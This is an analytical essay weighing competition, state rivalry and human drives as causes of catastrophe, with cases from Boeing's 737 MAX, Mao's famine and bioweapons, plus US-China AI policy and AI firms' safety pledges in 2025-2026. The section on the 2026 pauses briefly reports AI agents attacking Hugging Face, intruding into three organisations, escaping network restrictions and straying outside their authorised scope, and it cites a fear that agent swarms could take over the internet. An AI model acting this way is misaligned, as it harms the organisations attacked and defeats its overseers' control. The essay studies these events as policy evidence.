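The best-known recent case for blaming competition between firms began in December 2010, when Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular jet. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. But in 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets, and Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its old 737 instead. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. False readings triggered the software on two flights, and both crashed. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the crashes killed 346 people, 189 on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

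The House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the crashes, found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo. Managers cut costs and held to the schedule. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* quotes a committee member who said they even put countdown clocks in conference rooms. Boeing also wanted to spare its customers the expense of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required it. These choices are hard to explain without the fear of losing sales to Airbus.

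But production pressure was only one of five factors the committee named. The others were Boeing's faulty assumptions about design and performance, its culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did safety work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the company's influence over how the FAA supervised it. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The committee's Democratic majority staff explicitly rejected the idea of a single cause, as Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes,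 House report says*.

Waltz's objection to blaming war on human nature also applies to blaming these crashes on competition. Flying had become much safer over the decades in which Boeing and Airbus competed. In 2017, the year the 737 MAX entered service, nobody died in a crash of a commercial passenger jet anywhere in the world. Airbus was under pressure too, but its new jet had no comparable failure. The pressure on Boeing did rise sharply in 2011, which supports the corporate account, but a more independent FAA might have kept that pressure from endangering passengers. The case resembles the version of the invented two-state example in which a firm needs a waiver to skip its tests, because the market gave Boeing a reason to hurry and the regulator let it.

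Boeing's 737 MAX crashes can be explained without anyone at the company wishing to dominate, and state rivalry adds little to the explanation. The case is still worrying for AI because Boeing faced unusually strong penalties for carelessness. Its customers could go to Airbus, victims' families could sue, and the crashes cost the company more than $20 billion. If the prospect of such penalties did not make Boeing careful enough, weaker ones are unlikely to make an AI company careful about a disaster that mostly hurts strangers.

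### The Great Leap Forward

Catastrophic death tolls are easier to find under dictators. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed roughly 15 million to 45 million people, mostly between 1959 and 1961. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million deaths, and the historian Frank Dikötter estimated at least 45 million. The estimates differ so much because the official records are unreliable and researchers disagree about how many people would have died without the famine.

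Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. The party forced peasants into communes and moved millions of them from farming to steelmaking. Local officials reported impossibly large harvests, and the state collected grain as if the reports were true. The party began to moderate the Leap in spring 1959. That July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao. Mao treated the letter as an attack on his leadership, dismissed Peng and purged officials who shared his doubts. The party then returned to the original policies, and 1960 was the deadliest year of the famine.

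The human-drives account explains the purge well, since Mao protected his authority by silencing the people who could have corrected him. Historians disagree about how much of the famine to blame on him. Dikötter thinks Mao knew about the starvation and pressed on, and cites his remark in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut thinks Dikötter has misread the remark, and that Mao was discussing cuts to industrial projects.

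Some economists put more weight on institutions. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared showed in 2015 that China produced far more food in 1959 than its people needed to survive, and that regions which produced more per person had higher death rates in the famine. They attribute this to a planning system that could not adjust its demands when harvests fell, so the state took too much from places where it had expected a surplus. In 2011 James Kung and Shuo Chen compared provincial leaders and found that alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who could hope for promotion to full membership, took more grain from their provinces than full members did. Rank alone accounted for about 17% of the excess death rate. These officials were competing for promotion much as firms compete for customers, and their competition harmed other people.

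Rivalry between states also had some influence. Mao announced in Moscow in 1957 that China would overtake Britain in steel within 15 years, shortly after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a similar boast about the United States. China also exported about 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959, partly to pay for Soviet equipment, though no enemy was forcing it to do so during a famine. Mao's determination not to be contradicted probably explains why the disaster lasted so long, while the planning system and ambitious officials explain why his errors killed so many people. He may also have sincerely believed in the Great Leap Forward, and ideological conviction doesn't fit any of the three accounts.

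The famine also casts doubt on one premise of the human-drives account, that dependence on soldiers and officials has limited what rulers can do. Mao depended on a vast number of officials, and most of them obeyed while their neighbours starved. If fear and ambition can make people this obedient, replacing them with machines might change less than Hibbard expects. But Mao's dependence on others did eventually limit him, because he had to accept much of the retreat that other party leaders pushed for from late 1960 onwards. A ruler with an obedient machine bureaucracy would have had less reason to accept it.

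### Biological weapons

Rivalry between states does not always produce an arms race. On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced his decision to end the American biological weapons programme (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*), and he did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both superpowers had advanced capabilities in this field by the late 1960s, according to Tucker and Mahan (2009, *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*), so he was giving up a real capability. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, then banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

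Nixon had several reasons for renouncing biological weapons. He called their effects unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the programme. Germs are also cheap, so poorer countries could use them to acquire a weapon of mass destruction, and the United States had more to lose from that than anyone. Above all, it already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The General Advisory Committee had made much the same argument against the hydrogen bomb and lost. The results probably differed partly because American commanders saw a use for hydrogen bombs but very little for germs.

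The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

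The Soviet half of this story supports the geopolitical account, because it shows that a state may cheat on a promise that nobody can check. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write in their 2012 history of the programme that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too, so even a sincere American renunciation failed to reassure them. But professional ambition also helped to keep the programme going. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, which also brought money to a neglected field of Soviet science.

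Rivalry is less able to explain the American side. By 1980 the United States publicly suspected a Soviet violation, yet it did not rebuild its own arsenal. It held back alone for two decades while the Soviet Union kept building, and suffered no visible harm. A government can evidently hold back despite a rivalry if it thinks that falling behind is tolerable. That was easy to believe in 1969, because the generals had little use for biological weapons and no company was selling them. A government that wants AI for both its army and its economy would give up far more by holding back, and would have more reason to suspect that its rival had not done the same.

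## What governments have done

If rivalry between states is the main source of the danger, governments close to building very powerful AI can be expected to put speed ahead of safety, match one another's moves and refuse limits that might make them lose their position. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier AI, so the conduct of their two governments in 2025 and 2026 is the best available test. The test is imperfect because AI companies already want much of what a government afraid of its rivals would do for them. The most informative cases are those in which national security and company profits call for different policies.

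The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean what most people call AI. An American rule on "super intelligence" therefore concerns AI in general, including systems much less capable than people.

### Speed and safety in Washington

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended the decision by pointing to rivalry with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as saying that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". That July the administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", which opened with the claim that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Officials promised to remove regulatory barriers, discourage states from passing their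 own AI laws, speed up the construction of data centres and buy more AI for the government, above all for the military. They also recommended research into controlling AI systems and government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

American leaders have also cited China when refusing to slow down. In September 2026, after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower progress, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. He added that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). In a speech in Shenzhen that November, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation that might restrain AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

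These statements fit the geopolitical account almost perfectly, but politicians may mention China because it persuades people. Sacks cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so Trump can hardly have been responding to the model. That month he also told federal agencies to find ten regulations to repeal for every new one. This instruction covered industries where nobody talks about a race with China, so he would probably have opposed much AI regulation even without such a race.

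Biden's government worried about China at least as much as Trump's, yet Biden signed the order that Trump revoked. Reporters cited by Transformer say that Biden's senior officials brought every background conversation back to China. A defender of the geopolitical account can fairly reply that the order mostly made developers report their safety tests and slowed nobody down, but fear of China was still compatible with more than one safety policy.

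### Selling chips to a rival

Sales of advanced chips are a better test of whether a government fears a Chinese lead above all else. Training and running frontier AI takes huge numbers of these chips, the best ones come from the American company Nvidia, and Nvidia makes money by selling them to China. A government with that fear would stop the sales despite the lost revenue, but the United States has stopped them only some of the time.

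| Date | American action | Effect on China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, had anyone enforced it |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule | Looser than planned |
| January 2026 | It approves sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip | Looser |
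| November 2026 | It restricts the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tighter |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" and notes that the May 2025 retreat came amid protests from industry and American allies.

The rule of November 2026 addressed a large gap in export controls by restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant shift. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could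 therefore use them in Malaysia instead. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and publishes research on AI risk, describes four engineers who flew there from Beijing in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The engineers in Malaysia used about three times that amount. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

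The rule's origins are less consistent with a government that sees itself in a race for survival. BIS (2026) unusually stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department acted too late against Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports Trump's explanation that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump added that he understood both sides. If Trump was right about Lutnick, avoiding a trade conflict sometimes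 mattered more than slowing China's AI.

Sacks supported selling chips because he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American hardware than for China to build its own. He defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That is a contest for market share, which a country can lose this year and win back later, and it has little to do with a permanent lead in superintelligence. Sacks also said that "every month counts" because the American lead was only six to nine months. 80,000 Hours points out that this fits badly with his efforts to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales. It adds that the New York Times found he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy, and that Sacks says ethics officials approved.

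The four-year trend in chip controls therefore supports the geopolitical account. The reversals count against its strongest form, because a government convinced that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins everything would not have approved exports of the H200 chip.

### What China is racing towards

Beijing responded to the H200 approval by telling its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect the Chinese chip industry. By November 2026 Bessent described a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Here the two states do behave as the account predicts, since the United States restricted chips for its own security and China now limits its dependence on American chips for the same reason. The bank UBS forecasts that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up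 from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. American controls may therefore have hastened the independence that Sacks wanted to prevent.

China has pursued AGI much less intensively than the United States. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, Transformer notes, and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. China's economic planning body has compared AI to steam engines and electricity. The government has not moved to gather the country's computing power into a single project. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists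 also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

Public strategies are weak evidence of whether a country is racing to build AGI, since the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons while it expanded its secret programme. Computing power is better evidence, because a national AGI project would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But China is short of chips, so a lack of such data centres there could reflect the shortage rather than a decision not to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories in that position.

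China may also have little need to race while it can follow closely. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months to train its own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, lets a developer imitate a stronger model at a fraction of the cost. If following half a year behind is cheap and tolerable, the Chinese government can be ambitious about AI without racing. The safest conclusion is that Chinese companies are competing near the frontier and their government wants a strong AI industry, but that a state-led Chinese race to superintelligence remains unproven.

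### How large the American lead is

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, puts the American lead over China in AI at six to seven months. Its main source is the research group Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models are on average about seven months behind the American frontier, based on public release dates. The ChinaTalk article would add about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release quickly.

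ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans so closely. That figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated from experiments with distillation that copying lets the Chinese laboratories make up about six and a half of those months.

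A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if every doubling has the same effect, each accounts for about three and a quarter months. Copying then gives China the equivalent of two doublings, or a factor of four, which matches the claim by 80,000 Hours that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, Avi Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at 9 to 1, while 80,000 Hours puts it at 16 to 1. The two figures seem to measure different things.

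| Ratio | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | How much AI computing power each country produces | 80,000 Hours |
| 16 to 1 | The leading American laboratories and the Chinese laboratories, including what the latter rent abroad | ChinaTalk, from IFP |
| 9 to 1 | All the AI computing power of the two countries | Parrack |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |

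80,000 Hours describes 16 to 1 as the ratio of computing power between the United States and China. But it also uses the 13-month estimate and IFP's finding about distillation, so it has probably applied a figure about laboratories to whole countries. If so, 9 to 1 is the better figure for the countries and 16 to 1 for frontier laboratories. The two figures can both be right if leading laboratories control a larger share of computing power in the United States than in China.

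The predicted lead depends on the choice of ratio. At three and a quarter months per doubling, 16 to 1 implies a lead of 13 months and 9 to 1 implies about 10. The ratio between single laboratories, 3.5 to 1, implies about 6, which is roughly the lead that Epoch observes. If the lead depends on how much computing power one laboratory can put into its best model, computing power might explain the whole gap, and copying would matter much less than ChinaTalk argues.

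The same rule of thumb suggests that even strict chip controls would gain little time. IFP estimates that rented computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing all the rented capacity would raise the ratio from 16 to about 21 and lengthen the expected lead by less than a month and a half. Losing the smuggled chips as well would raise the ratio to 29 and bring the total gain to just under three months. DeepSeek and other small laboratories could be affected much more, because they have no profitable business to support them while they wait for chips.

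Parrack and ChinaTalk both conclude that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments cannot run side by side. An American laboratory could therefore slow down a good deal before a Chinese one was moving faster. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies depend on copying American models, so if American companies spent six more months testing each new model before release, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to copy it.

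The second argument weakens if copying stops. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data available to copiers by 90–99%, although it expects people to find ways around them. Without copying, China would fall further behind, but its progress would no longer depend on American progress, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by a full month. A six-month pause like the one Aschenbrenner imagined would then use up nearly all of a six- or seven-month lead, unless the lead had grown first.

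Neither estimate is firm, because Parrack assumes that slowing down is wise on safety grounds and ChinaTalk relies on scarce evidence about distillation. Still, if both are roughly right, the danger of being overtaken does not force the United States to develop AI at full speed, and something else must explain why so many Americans think it does.

### Would any lead be enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the explanation is psychological. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could slow down comfortably. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that they wanted the largest lead possible.

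Qian argues that measurements do not settle the matter because people keep finding other ways China might be winning. She names six: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the popularity of Chinese models that anyone can download, and the spread of AI through the economy. Some of these fears rest on poor evidence. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips.

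Offensive realists would expect much the same behaviour, but they would blame the lack of any authority above states. Qian blames anxiety and bad information, which people could in principle correct. The missile gap is a discouraging precedent, because the United States continued its build-up after learning that the Soviet Union was not ahead.

Some of the fears Qian criticises are reasonable, though. An army that uses good AI everywhere might defeat one that uses excellent AI in a few places, so governments should watch more than the frontier lead. Parrack's numbers are somewhat reassuring here. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

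If Qian's argument is correct, it undermines every plan to build a lead first and use it for safety later, because those who hold the lead would never think the time had come to use it. The geopolitical account would then describe American behaviour well, but that behaviour would be caused partly by how Americans see China, not only by what China does.

### Who promoted the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim (2026) trace who promoted the idea of an AI race with China from 2017 to 2025, and Lu summarises their work in Transformer. The idea began with China's national AI strategy of 2017, and American companies soon started promoting it for commercial reasons.

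The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competition when they questioned him over Facebook's handling of personal data. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning to Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When Trump's officials asked for advice on their AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal it made, including looser copyright rules.

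The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, found the same argument in earlier campaigns against a federal data protection law and against antitrust reforms in 2022. It says companies have more recently also used the idea of a race to seek subsidies and government investment.

This history supports the corporate account, because it shows firms using rivalry between states to escape rules that would have slowed them down. A lobbyist's claim can still be true, and Lu accepts that some promoters believed what they said. Not all of them stood to profit. Under Biden, some of the officials and researchers behind the chip controls worried about catastrophic risk and feared what might happen if a dictatorship built AGI first. Two of the most influential research centres were funded by Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation which shares that concern. Transformer has its own stake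 in the story, since its main funder is that foundation under a new name.

Companies also disagreed about what the race with China required. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Because the goal of beating China can justify either policy, it explains rather little about which one a government will choose, and leaves more room for commercial interests to influence the choice.

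### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Many in China suspect that American calls for restraint are also part of the competition. Qi interviewed Chinese experts for the state-run newspaper Global Times after the September debate about slowing down. They thought both the Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who refused were trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". The Foreign Ministry was more measured, warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for the open development of AI.

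The suspicion has some basis, because the American essay that proposed slowing down also proposed tighter chip controls. A plan that slows the United States a little and China a lot would preserve the American lead, whatever its author intended. This creates a security dilemma, because Americans who think the controls make a slowdown safe are asking China to trust a proposal that would leave it behind.

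At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The main difference is that the Americans call the subject super intelligence and the Chinese call it AI. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

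A warning channel is useful only if each government knows when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on what counts as serious. The channel therefore depends on the kind of domestic rules that Johnson thought companies could do without. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had still said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

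Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule, but the meeting went ahead and was friendly. Afterwards Bessent said in an interview that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

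In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Shenzhen extended that idea to other forces. This counts somewhat against the prediction that rivals refuse limits. Yet neither side gives up much by accepting this limit in peacetime, because few generals want a machine to start a war on its own. The limit also doesn't slow AI development, and neither side can easily check whether the other's software waits for a person. In a war, each side would face pressure to drop the limit, because it might lose to an enemy that doesn't wait for human approval.

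## What AI firms have done

If competition makes AI companies careless, we would expect their safety promises to weaken when rivals advance, and no company to hold back for long while others continue. Two cases from the start of the current boom fit this well, since both companies were cautious about releasing a chatbot until a competitor did. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk. Google had also kept its chatbots from the public, but released one less than four months after ChatGPT. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes Google as unprepared for the race even though it had developed the underlying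 technology.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later summarised it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It has since widened the exceptions based on rivals' behaviour. In 2023 it allowed for loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor, Anthropic would now stop for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

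Anthropic's explanation fits the corporate account, which blames competition between firms. Anthropic wrote in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also thought that no company could meet some of the old requirements alone, and that Washington had become hostile to regulation. It promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, but it now promises restraint mainly when it has a large lead and would lose little by pausing.

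OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. OpenAI writes that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

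Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10, and a careless rival releases an equally capable system with safeguards that rate 3. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4. The requirement to stay above the rival prevents two companies from endlessly undercutting each other, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

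### Testing time and money

The best public evidence that AI firms have lowered their standards, and not just given themselves permission to, concerns testing time. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024, employees told the Washington Post that the company had compressed testing of a later model, GPT-4o, into a single week to meet a launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers were getting only days, and linked the change to pressure from competitors. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible for routine checks, but it still takes skilled people a lot of time to find out what a model can do for someone who tries hard to misuse it.

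These companies also need enormous sums from investors who expect a return. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion in one funding round and that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. He believes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincere about the dangers of AI but not worried enough to delay the share sale.

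Trout describes an existential race for market share that distorts how AI companies divide their research spending. He also lists overconfidence, which is common in young industries full of venture-backed start-ups. An overconfident founder would take too many risks even without competitors, so competition probably does not explain all of the companies' haste.

### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026 the two leading companies did something that the corporate account makes unlikely. Both stopped some of their work.

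| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | What came before | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training that prepares its newest models for release | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | The same attack | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Its own models' intrusions into three organisations | Several weeks for the training |
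| 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent's escape from network restrictions | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Open-ended |

OpenAI and Anthropic chose these measures themselves, but most of the measures followed incidents that outsiders could see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced an injured company, a great deal of bad publicity and, by September, a Senate inquiry, so it had selfish reasons to stop and repair its safeguards. This is consistent with the corporate account, which predicts that companies will neglect rare failures that have not happened yet.

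OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain on the corporate account. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company gave up a release planned for the following month because of a problem it had found privately, before any customer had used the model. But it was already under investigation, and a second public disaster would have harmed it more than the first. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can restrain itself without a new incident, but weaker evidence that it would have done so in a year with no incidents at all.

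Anthropic's Mythos models are an earlier example. Siegler traces the caution of 2026 to these models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer security. He also notes that both companies have held models back. But a company gives up less by holding back a release than by stopping development, because it can still use the model internally to help build the next one.

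OpenAI's first pauses were short. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* still described the largest training run as on hold in mid-September, but according to OpenAI, it restarted the run on 28 August. Six days later, the company began to release GPT-6 Astra, the model whose dangers had prompted much of the concern. The September pause was to end when a condition was met rather than on a set date.

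OpenAI's rivals kept launching models while it paused. On 7 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place, with 53 points, on an index of model ability published by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to widen its pause, and by the end of the month the new model led the index with 58. Google announced its own frontier model on 30 September. The pauses cannot have caused these launches, since a model takes months to build. Investors were apparently not put off by OpenAI's decision to pause. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If investors tolerate pauses this readily, companies may have more room for restraint than they claim, although a few weeks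 is too short to show what a six-month pause would do.

Siegler lists some less flattering explanations for the August lull. The companies may have wanted to keep newcomers out, cut spending before selling shares, or conceal a shortage of computing power. He thinks they may also have disliked what they saw at the frontier. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, but if profit is used to explain both a company's haste and its pauses, no behaviour could contradict the theory. A fair test needs a case in which caution clearly costs a company money, its rivals carry on, and no scandal is pushing it to be cautious. The decision not to release Claude in 2022 met these conditions for about a year, until competition ended the delay.

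### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two rounds of pauses, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that made slowing down a mainstream proposal. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the harm would grow from there.

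When others called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers need to understand. Amodei believes that if companies spent an extra year or two on safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By pacing, he means that companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it.

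Amodei's plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did, but made no such promise about speed. Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This closely fits the corporate account, since a company can admit evaluators without falling behind, but would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

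Antitrust law is an obstacle to coordination, because an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. Amodei therefore wants the government's help. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

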